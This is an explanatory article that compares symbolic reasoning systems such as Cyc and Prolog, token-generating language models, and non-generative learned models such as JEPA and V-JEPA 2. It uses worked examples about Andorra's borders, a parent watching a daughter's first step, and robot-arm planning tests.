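# Symbolic and non-generative reasoning systems as alternatives to language models

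## How symbolic, generative and non-generative systems reach an answer

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce an answer one small piece of text at a time. A symbolic system holds knowledge as explicit statements and applies stated rules to derive conclusions from them. A non-generative learned model scores possible answers or predicts an abstract representation of the answer, without writing the answer out. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted in training. Researchers disagree about which of these is the best basis for machine reasoning. Many now work on neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

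*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates deduction with Andorra, a small state between France and Spain: countries have borders, Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders. Douglas Lenat led Cyc, a very large hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. Any of the systems above can answer "yes" to "Does Andorra have borders?", but they reach that answer in quite different ways.

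### Answering by rule

A symbolic system has a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules, and an inference engine, the program that derives conclusions from them. For the Andorra question the knowledge base needs only two entries:

Country(Andorra)

∀x (Country(x) → HasBorders(x))

The rule is "for any x, if x is a country, then x has borders". The engine substitutes Andorra, a country, for x and infers HasBorders(Andorra). This is *modus ponens*, the inference of Q from "if P then Q" and P.

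An engine can start from the stored facts and apply rules until it reaches the wanted conclusion, which is called forward chaining, or it can start from the question, which is called backward chaining. Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explains that Prolog, a programming language that grew out of work on logic in the early 1970s, treats a rule of the form "B if A₁ and A₂" as an instruction to prove B by proving A₁ and A₂. Given HasBorders(Andorra) as its goal, a Prolog program finds the rule about countries, takes Country(Andorra) as its new goal, and stops when it finds that fact in the knowledge base. Other engines use proof by contradiction. They add "Andorra has no borders" to the knowledge base, combine statements until two conflict, and conclude that the added statement is false.

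Gazdar and Mellish give a textbook example of a slightly larger knowledge base, which lists pairs of neighbouring European countries, including Spain and Andorra, and Andorra and France. A rule makes two countries neighbours if the list has them in either order, so a program can infer that France borders Andorra even though the list only has the pair in the other order. The list has no entry for Monaco, so a query about whether Monaco borders France fails. Prolog reports this as "false", although it has established only that it cannot derive the statement. Lenat and Marcus's account of what deduction requires includes distinguishing between failing to conclude P and concluding that P is false. How often such gaps matter depends on a system's coverage, which is the share of questions that come up in use that it has the knowledge to answer.

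### Answering by generating text

A language model has no separate list of facts and no inference engine. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how it processes text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a series of layers then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding text, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier. A last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

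pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

After "Does Andorra have borders?" the model might give a probability of 0.95 to "Yes", 0.03 to "Andorra" (the start of a full sentence) and 0.01 to "No", to take invented figures. The program then picks a token by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question q and on the tokens already written:

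P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

With the invented figures, about one run in a hundred would start with "No". A developer can avoid the random draw by always taking the most probable token, but in practice outputs sometimes still vary.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the network on large amounts of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Whatever lets the model continue sentences about Andorra correctly is spread over billions of weights, rather than entered by a developer as the statement that Andorra is a country. Developers then train the model further on example instructions and responses, and on people's ratings of its outputs.

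Some models are also trained to produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text the model generates before its final answer. For Andorra, it might be "Andorra is a landlocked country, and countries have borders", followed by "Yes". The intermediate text can change the answer because it becomes part of the input for every later token. Keller and Eisenmann report that a chain of thought improves performance on various tasks involving logic. It may read exactly like a symbolic system's derivation, but the model produces it token by token, like any other text, and no engine checks that the conclusion follows.

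### Answering by scoring candidates

*VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a learned model for images and text that can answer a question without generating any words. JEPA stands for "joint embedding predictive architecture". An embedding is a vector that represents the content of, for example, a picture or a sentence. The model predicts the embedding of the answer instead of predicting the answer's tokens as a language model would.

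To put the Andorra question to such a model, a user would supply an image along with the words, say a map of the Pyrenees. An encoder compresses the map into vectors. A predictor combines these with the question and outputs ŝ, its prediction for the embedding of the answer. The system also converts each candidate answer c, here "yes" and "no", into an embedding E(c), and returns the candidate that lies nearest to the prediction:

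answer = the c with the highest similarity between ŝ and E(c)

Training adjusts the weights so that ŝ moves towards the embedding of the correct answer and away from those of other answers in the same batch. The model uses no rules about countries and makes no random draw when it answers. Someone must supply the candidate answers, and the model returns the nearest one even if all of them are wrong.

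Non-generative models can share many components with generative ones. The predictor in *VL-JEPA* is initialized with layers from Llama 3, Meta's language model. For open-ended tasks such as captioning a picture, a decoder converts the predicted embedding into text when a user needs it.

### Determinism, soundness, truth and intelligibility

People often confuse four properties when they discuss these systems. Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. Soundness means that any conclusion the system derives holds in every situation where all its premises hold. Truth means that a conclusion matches the world, so the answer that Andorra has borders is true however a program reaches it. Intelligibility means that a person can follow how the system reached its conclusion.

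A system can have any one of these and lack the rest, as some invented examples show.

| System | Deterministic | Sound | True | Intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A badly trained neural network that always returns its top-scoring answer, "Andorra has no borders" | Yes | No | No | No |
| A theorem prover that picks among false premises at random and prints million-line proofs of false conclusions | No | Yes | No | No |
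| A language model that says Andorra has borders, in different words on each run | No | No | Yes | No |
| A program that picks at random from a list of readable fallacies, such as "Countries have borders, Ohio has borders, so Ohio is a country" | No | No | No | Yes |

Real systems usually combine several of the properties, which makes it easier to mistake one for another. If someone enters the rule "every country has a coast" into a deterministic symbolic system, the program will conclude on every run that landlocked Andorra has a coast. This conclusion is false, even though it follows from the premises and anyone can read the derivation. Barua defines soundness as "no false conclusions" and attributes it partly to deterministic computation. That definition works only where the premises are true. Soundness also doesn't depend on determinism, since a sound engine may try its rules in random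 order.

In Lenat and Marcus's worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and a reasoning engine must determine whether that person is smiling. It derives the answer "yes" by contradiction from six general statements, such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Lenat and Marcus call the reasoning "100% logically sound", but the statements are default rules, which hold only in the absence of an exception, so the derivation is a strong argument rather than a proof. They add that a long chain of such rules can lead to an error even if each one is usually right. If six rules each hold in 95% of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all six hold together in only about 74% of cases.

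Researchers disagree about which of these properties reasoning requires. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and slightly over 55% of them chose to answer the questions on reasoning. Of those, 72.5% said that a process must be able to provide explanations to count as reasoning, but only 37.4% said that it must guarantee correct results (AAAI, 2025).

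### From expert systems to language models

The best-known argument for symbolic AI is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can acquire general intelligence through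 further organisation. Newell and Simon treated this as an empirical claim that could be false, and supported it with working programs and psychological studies of how people solve problems. They also thought that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating candidate solutions and testing each one, so symbolic AI involved a kind of generation from early on.

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers turned from general problem-solving to expert systems, which applied specialists' knowledge in one narrow field. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 history column in Communications of the ACM, describes Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Mycin's developers later extracted its inference engine as Emycin, so that others could add rules from their own fields. A prominent commercial example was XCON, also called R1, which configured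 computers sold by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

The boom was over by the early 1990s. By 1989 Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford anything similar. Senator attributes the decline to maintenance costs, the systems' inability to learn, and their brittleness, meaning that they failed abruptly on cases slightly outside those their builders had in mind. Historians of the field call the slump that followed an "AI winter", but they disagree about whether it was the first. Senator dates an earlier one to the mid-1970s, while according to Communications of the ACM, AI research grew steadily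 through the 1970s. Cyc, which Lenat had begun in the 1980s, continued.

Learned models took the place of expert systems. Cheap general-purpose computers had displaced the specialised machines that ran expert systems, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the same computers gave researchers enough power to run neural networks with many layers. A breakthrough in image recognition followed in 2012, and the transformer, the network design that modern language models use, was introduced in 2017. Senator counted two papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at AAAI's 2023 conference and 264 at the 2025 one. The success of these models reopened Newell and Simon's question, because language models store information as vectors and nobody designed them to manipulate symbols. It is unclear whether they count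 against the "necessary" half of the hypothesis. Keller and Eisenmann cite research that found intermediate symbolic representations inside trained models, and a defender of the hypothesis could take those as the symbols it requires.

Most people who defend symbolic methods today want to combine them with neural networks. Lenat worked on Cyc for four decades, yet he and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) doubt that a system built purely from expert knowledge could cope with images and sound without using neural networks for that work. In the AAAI survey, 76.9% of those who answered the questions on reasoning rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, and 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. It is unclear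 what 50% means here, and people who choose to answer questions about reasoning may value symbolic methods more than their colleagues do. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* covered the survey for a general audience and also presented symbolic methods as an addition to neural networks.

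## The case for explicit knowledge and logical inference

Lenat and Marcus begin their case for symbolic systems by arguing that training on text makes a language model's answers plausible without making them correct. They cite a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and received a reference to a nonexistent article, with the name of a real journal and of people who had published in it. Lenat and Marcus think models make such mistakes because they lack knowledge of how the world works, including things so obvious that people rarely write them down. A web search for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" finds millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. When they asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong.

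Their alternative is to write this knowledge down as general rules and have an inference engine work out the particular cases. A rule with variables covers cases its writer never thought of. d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, gives the example that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. The rule holds for towers of blocks, numbers and planets.

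Cyc's developers relied on general rules to save work. To conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals, a program can use the fact that no moose is a mouse. But the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would need on the order of a hundred million such facts. The developers instead pointed Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule: if neither of two groups is a subgroup of the other, assume they have no members in common. Cyc can also use general rules to work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although probably no text mentions them.

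### Sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI

Lenat and Marcus list 16 capabilities that they think a general AI needs before people can trust it where errors have serious consequences. The items fall into six families, though Lenat and Marcus do not group them.

| Family | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of inference | Deduction, induction, abduction, analogy | Expecting most members of a new species to have eight legs because the first one did (induction); assuming that the chairs in a room are the ones that were there last night (abduction) |
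| Complex statements | Quantifiers, modal operators, contexts | Telling "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother"; following "Jane believes that…"; keeping track of when and where a statement is true |
| Fallible knowledge | Defeasibility, pro and con arguments | Withdrawing an answer when new information arrives; weighing reasons for and against a choice of college |
| Self-knowledge | Explanation, meta-knowledge | Giving the source of each fact behind an answer; marking a wild guess as a guess |
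| Dealing with people | Theory of mind, explicit ethics | Using simpler words with a child; following ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| Practical capacity | Speed, language and embodiment, broad and deep knowledge | Replying fast enough for a conversation; understanding idioms and sarcasm |

They say the language models of 2023 struggled with most of these, except for speed, breadth of knowledge and "the wisdom of the crowd" reasoning. They also concede that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, handled ordinary language better than Cyc did. They put the most emphasis on explanation, arguing that a model that cannot show what knowledge an answer depends on is unsuitable for uses such as medical decisions.

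Lenat and Marcus did not score any model against the list. They cite a handful of reported failures and a few questions they put to ChatGPT themselves, which is weak evidence about models released since. Most of the requirements also describe behaviour that a language model could produce without using logic. Explanation and explicit ethics come closest to requiring a symbolic system, because they call for knowledge and principles that people can inspect. For the rest, the case for logic depends on whether it produces the behaviour more reliably than training does.

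### The first-step example

The example of the parent who sees a daughter's first step shows in detail what logic can do. Lenat and Marcus begin by stating the situation in logic, where ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In slightly simplified notation:

A0. ∃p ∃d ∃e (Person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ Event(e) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d) ∧ ¬∃f (Event(f) ∧ action(f, Walking) ∧ performer(f, d) ∧ startsBefore(f, e)))

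Here p is the parent, d is the daughter and e is the event of her walking. The last part, from ¬∃f onwards, means that there was no earlier event in which she walked. Six common-sense rules connect the situation to the question:

- A1. People love their children.
- A2. Finding out that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- A3. You smile when something makes you happy.
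- A4. For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
- A5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
- A6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

Each rule has a logical form too. A1, for example, becomes:

∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

The engine uses proof by contradiction, so it adds the negated question NQ:

NQ. ¬expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling)

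The table below shows one way to derive the contradiction. Lenat and Marcus spell out only the first two steps.

| Step | Statements combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A6 and A1 | People love their daughters |
| 2 | Step 1 and A0 | loves(p, d) |
| 3 | A4 and A0 | By walking, d has achieved something significant |
| 4 | A5 and A0 | p knows that d is walking |
| 5 | A2 and steps 2, 3 and 4 | The event makes p happy |
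| 6 | A3 and step 5 | expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling) |
| 7 | Step 6 and NQ | Contradiction |

The engine takes A0 to A6 as true, so it rejects NQ and concludes that the parent is smiling.

Written out in full, the derivation has two gaps. A4 applies to people, but no statement establishes that the daughter is a person, so step 3 does not strictly follow. Step 5 requires the parent to know that this is the girl's first step, but A5 establishes only that the parent knows she is walking. Two more rules would fix this, such as "people's children are people" and "parents usually know whether their child has walked before". Lenat and Marcus may have left these out for brevity, but an engine can't fill them in as a human reader does. A defender of symbolic systems could reply that the gaps are easy to find and repair because every premise is visible, while a critic could point out that even a simple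 example needed more rules than Lenat and Marcus supplied.

Cyc can also use the derivation to explain its conclusion. The parent is smiling because the event made them happy, and it made them happy because they saw someone they love achieve something significant. They love her because she is their daughter, daughters are children, and people love their children. If the user then asks why people love their children, Cyc can give the source of that rule. It uses templates to turn these steps into English, and Lenat and Marcus describe the result as somewhat stilted but readable.

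### Why the result is an argument and not a proof

The contradiction in step 7 means only that at least one of the statements is false. Because A1 to A5 are default rules, the false one need not be NQ. If the parent is not smiling, one of the defaults has failed. Perhaps the parent and daughter are estranged, or the parent is too anxious about a fall to smile.

In classical logic, a conclusion still follows when you add premises, but in default reasoning new information can defeat it. It would also be a mistake to treat the six rules, the situation and "the parent is not smiling" as all strictly true, because together they are contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

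Cyc handles this by collecting arguments for and against each possible answer and applying further rules to choose between them, such as one that favors more specific arguments over more general ones. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc has an argument for each language and selects the one for Basque. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers typically are not, and a particular gym teacher may be.

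Cyc's developers first tried to handle uncertainty by giving every statement a number. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains why they stopped. Nobody knew the actual probabilities, and people who build expert systems this way end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outweigh another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The developers kept numbers only where they had statistics, and otherwise recorded comparisons such as "A is less likely than B". However, ranking arguments does not give the probability that the top-ranked one is right, which a user making an important decision may well want.

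They also attached each statement to one or more contexts. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is a reasonable default in daily life but fails during heart surgery or in total darkness. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and still answer that there are none in the real world. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

### The trade-off between expressiveness and speed

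The first-step example uses six rules, while Cyc has tens of millions. How quickly an engine can search that many rules depends partly on the language they are written in. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that correct reasoning becomes far harder as the language becomes more expressive.

One of the simplest options is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between pairs of things, such as "Andorra borders France". A program can look up these links very quickly, but it can't use them to state the difference between these two sentences:

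Every Swede has a king: ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y))

Every Swede has a mother: ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y))

In the first, one person x is the king of every Swede. In the second, each Swede may have a different mother. First-order logic can express this difference because it has variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". People also talk about beliefs, wishes and other statements, as in Lenat's example "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". Cyc began with a simpler language, in which each concept had a list of slots, and its developers found such sentences awkward to state. They had trouble even with "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", because it relates three things instead of two. By the late 1980s they had replaced that language with CycL, which contains all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements.

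Reasoning in expressive languages is slow partly because they let people state incomplete knowledge. Suppose a knowledge base contains only the fact that Ann is in France or Spain. To check whether something follows, an engine may have to consider both possibilities. If Ben is also in one of two places, there are four combinations, and each further either-or statement doubles the number. In teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate that 30 such statements give 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

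Many systems avoid this explosion by allowing either-or statements only in limited forms. Prolog's rules are Horn clauses, which are one such form. But it is hard to know in advance which restrictions will be enough. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) found that the computational difficulty of one kind of inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

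A further problem is that full first-order logic is only semi-decidable. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a suitable prover will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the prover may search forever. A user who has waited an hour can't tell whether the search will ever end.

Lenat and Marcus accept that most symbolic systems restrict their language to run at a tolerable speed, but dismiss the restricted languages as "baby-talk". They think only higher-order logic, which allows statements about relations and about other statements, can express everything people say to each other.

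### How Cyc reasons quickly

Cyc's developers separated the system's knowledge from its reasoning methods. At what they call the epistemological level, every statement is in CycL. At the heuristic level, Cyc also stores the same knowledge in other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

One specialised reasoner handles transitive relations such as "is located in". To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might follow dozens of links. The specialised reasoner stores everything that follows from such links ahead of time, so it needs only one lookup. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

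When Cyc receives a question, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on it goes first. All the reasoners can then use the result, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or reaches its time limit. If Cyc is too slow in a new application, the developers show its chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid so many steps. The developers created the chemical reasoner this way, because chemists have a special notation that makes equations easier to balance.

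Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds. They give no benchmark results to support this, and outsiders can't easily check it. In his obituary of Lenat, Marcus writes that Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view is that it is proprietary.

They also claim that Cyc overcomes the trade-off between expressiveness and speed, but it is more accurate to say that Cyc gets both by giving up completeness, the ability to derive every conclusion that follows from the premises. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had made this exchange. Many of Cyc's fast reasoners work on restricted forms, so Cyc in effect chooses a restricted language for each part of a problem. Linear equations, for instance, are among Brachman and Levesque's examples of a language that permits efficient reasoning.

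### The general prover that Cyc's developers switched off

Cyc also used to have a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on anything in CycL. It was so slow that Cyc used it only as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat reports that the prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the problem went back decades. Around 2013 his team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

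The footnote suggests that Cyc cannot draw every conclusion its knowledge supports. Its language is general, but its reasoning depends on a large collection of methods for particular kinds of problem. If a conclusion follows from the stored rules but no combination of these methods can reach it, Cyc will not find it until a programmer writes a new one. Its developers therefore have to supply reasoning methods by hand as well as knowledge.

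Soundness also becomes harder to establish. A basic theorem prover may use only a few rules of inference, which people can check once. In a system with over 1,100 reasoners, a conclusion is certain to follow from its premises only if every reasoner involved works correctly and has a copy of the knowledge that matches the original.

The footnote is much weaker evidence against general theorem proving itself. The prover only received questions that the other reasoners had failed to settle, and Lenat does not say how long it had on each. General provers have had more success with other large knowledge bases. *Converting the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology to Typed First-order Form* (2023) concerns SUMO, another broad collection of formal statements, and describes first-order logic as a good compromise between expressiveness and efficiency. According to *Applying the Closed World Assumption to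 SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018), the provers Vampire and E work efficiently on large first-order ontologies, partly because they can select the statements likely to matter before they search. The 2018 paper still lists semi-decidability as an obstacle.

Statistical learning can also help guide the search. In *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) trained a model to predict which sub-questions were likely to have answers, and found that using these predictions to order the search improved its performance. Two of the three worked at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc. A bad prediction can make an engine run out of time before it finds an answer, but it can't make the engine accept a conclusion that doesn't follow.

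### The commercial version of the argument

UnlikelyAI, which sells neurosymbolic software, now makes a similar case to businesses. In *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, its founder, William Tunstall-Pedoe (writing as williamtp), proposes using neural networks to convert documents into a structured form and a symbolic program to do the reasoning. He thinks that Cyc and similar projects fell short because people had to build them by hand, and that language models can now do most of that work.

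One of the company's products turns an insurance policy into what it calls a Policy Tree. For example, a hypothetical policy might cover water damage if a pipe burst suddenly and the house had been empty for less than 30 days. The tree would contain both conditions and require both to be met. A neural network might still judge from the claimant's description whether the pipe burst suddenly, but once both conditions had been assessed, the verdict would always follow from the rules. Tunstall-Pedoe writes that every language model his company tested made errors when asked directly whether a policy covered a claim, but he gives no figures.

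He also claims, more strongly, that "in a symbolic reasoner, hallucination is not a code path". He argues that if the knowledge needed to answer a question is missing, the system has no way to generate anything incorrect and can reply that it doesn't know. An inference engine does not make up an answer from likely words, but if it uses default rules, missing knowledge can still lead it to a false conclusion. In the first-step example, an engine with no record of an estrangement will conclude that the parent loves the daughter and is smiling. It can't reply "don't know", because nothing in its knowledge base indicates that an exception applies.

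A neural network can also introduce errors when it converts the document. Tunstall-Pedoe accepts this, but argues that the company only has to convert a policy once and can check the result carefully before using it for thousands of claims. This argument is reasonable for documents that rarely change. TechRound reports that the company's system achieved 99% precision in a pilot with SBS Insurance Services. That figure comes from the vendor, and precision usually measures the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, not how many answers it missed or declined to give.

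UnlikelyAI's vice-president of engineering compares symbolic systems to spreadsheets in TechRadar's *AI conversations at Davos have sprinted ahead* (2026). Nobody worries that a spreadsheet will replace a calculated result with one that merely sounds right. The comparison works well for determinism, since the same numbers and formulas always give the same total. It also works fairly well for intelligibility, because a user can click on a cell and read its formula.

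Explicit rules are less useful for ensuring that a conclusion is true, because they can be applied correctly to incomplete information. The UK lost track of 16,000 Covid cases because an old Excel file format limited the number of rows, an incident Willison mentions in *The Tyranny of Spreadsheets*. Correct formulas would not have recovered the missing records. Similarly, if a neural network drops a clause while converting an insurance policy into a symbolic program, the program will apply the remaining clauses correctly and may still reach the wrong verdict.

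People also trust important spreadsheets partly because someone has checked them. In *Snobby About Excel*, Davies describes a rule among serious professionals that they could tinker in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild and check anything real and public. The alternative was an undocumented file full of brittle links and unexplained numbers.

Spreadsheets also have an easier task. The user decides what each cell means and usually enters numbers, so the program does not have to interpret ordinary language, which most symbolic software does badly, as acknowledged in the TechRadar article. In his companion essay, *The Trust Ceiling*, williamtp classes traditional software as symbolic. That is a fair use of the word, but the reliability of a payroll program is weak evidence about a system that has to work out whether a parent is smiling.

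## The case for learned systems that predict without generating

A person carrying a full cup across a room uses knowledge that nobody has written down as rules, such as how far the cup can tilt before it spills. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines should learn this kind of knowledge by observation, as animals do. He thinks learning to generate text or pictures is the wrong way to acquire it. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) points out that AI systems can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table.

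In the lecture, LeCun compares how much data a language model and a child receive. He estimates a language model's training text at about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time two million optic nerve fibres carrying about one byte per second each would have delivered 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison is rough, because visual input is nearly identical from one moment to the next, while text is highly condensed.

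LeCun accepts that generative prediction "works great for text". A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. A network trained instead to predict pixels with the smallest average error produces blurry pictures. For example, a ball equally likely to roll left or right appears as a faint smear in both places.

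Generators can avoid blurry predictions by sampling one possible future, so LeCun's claim that generation does not work for images and video now looks too strong. According to its announcement, World Labs' generative model *Atlas* (2026) can produce up to a minute of video from one or more images. LeCun's better argument is that generation takes unnecessary effort, because a generator has to fill in every leaf on a tree even though a robot driving past needs almost none of that detail.

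### From an observation to an action

LeCun (2022) set out his alternative in a position paper, written while he was at Meta. Take a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. As in *VL-JEPA*, an encoder turns the camera image x₀ into an embedding s₀, but the predictor combines it with a possible action a₀, such as "move 5 cm left", instead of a question. Its output ŝ₁ is the predicted embedding after the action:

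s₀ = Enc(x₀)

ŝ₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀)

The predictor is a world model, a representation of how the world changes. To look further ahead, the system feeds ŝ₁ back into it with another action. A cost function C then gives the predicted outcome a number, for example its distance from the embedding of a photograph of the cup on the shelf. The system searches for the actions with the lowest cost:

best plan = the a₀, …, a_{T−1} that minimise C(ŝ_T)

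The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun traces the idea of planning with a world model to control theory of the early 1960s. In his version, a neural network learns both the representation and the predictions from data.

During training, developers compare each prediction with the embedding of what the camera recorded next. This creates a loophole. If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the predictions are always perfect and also useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a training formula that prevents it:

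loss = average of ‖Pred(Enc(xₜ), aₜ) − Enc(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(Enc)

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty, R, on embeddings that bunch together, and λ sets its strength. LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University developed this penalty, which pushes the embeddings towards an evenly spread cloud. The formula does not require the network to reconstruct an image, so the encoder can discard whatever does not help predict the next embedding.

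LeCun also wants predictors that work on several time scales. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level of the system sets reaching the airport as the first goal, and the level below plans how to get there by walking down to the street and taking a taxi.

### Choosing the answer with the lowest energy

LeCun describes inference in terms of energy, a number that is low when two things fit together and high when they do not. Given an observation or question x, the system returns

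answer = the y that minimises E(x, y)

In a sudoku, x could be the printed digits, y a way of filling the grid, and E the number of broken rules. Any grid with zero energy is a solution. But in LeCun's proposal, E is largely learned, so the answer with the lowest energy may still be wrong.

For a JEPA such as *VL-JEPA*, JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* gives the energy as

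E(x, y, z) = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z))

Here D measures distance, and z stands for whatever x leaves open, such as which way the ball will roll.

A language model can also be described in terms of energy. If P(y | x) is the probability that it gives to a whole answer, then −log P(y | x) is an energy, and the most probable answer is the one that minimises it. In practice, however, a language model normally fixes each token before it produces the next, whereas an energy-based system can start with a complete candidate and revise any part of it. An energy-based system also doesn't need probabilities that add up to one, which are impractical to compute over something like all possible videos.

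*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) applies energy-based inference to the network design behind language models. The network assigns an energy to a candidate prediction, and the program changes the prediction in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. One version follows the design of GPT, so energy-based inference can be applied to text. The paper acknowledges that energy-based models had been hard to scale up and that no large general-purpose one was publicly known.

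### V-JEPA 2 and its robot tests

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tried planning in embedding space on real robots. The team, mostly from Meta, included LeCun. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with records of the arm's movements.

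The researchers used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They gave it each goal as a photograph, and the energy of a plan was the distance between the predicted embedding and the photograph's embedding. The program drew 800 candidate actions at random, centred the next draw on those with the lowest energy, and repeated this for ten rounds. The search therefore uses random sampling to propose actions, but selects among them by their energy.

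The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which learns to imitate demonstrated actions and does no planning. Each model had ten trials per task in each laboratory, and the table shows the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
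| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A second comparison is more directly relevant because it involves a model that generates video. The team fine-tuned this model, Cosmos, and used it as the world model in the same kind of planner. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of those with a cup and 50% of those with a box. Both succeeded in 20% of trials at grasping a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

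*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as a speed advantage of roughly 15 times under comparable conditions. But the planner tried only 80 candidates per round with Cosmos, against 800 with V-JEPA 2-AC, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster per candidate. The smaller search may also explain some of Cosmos's failures. A defender of JEPA could answer that the search had to be smaller because generating video is slow, and that in 16 seconds Cosmos could have tried only about five candidates per round.

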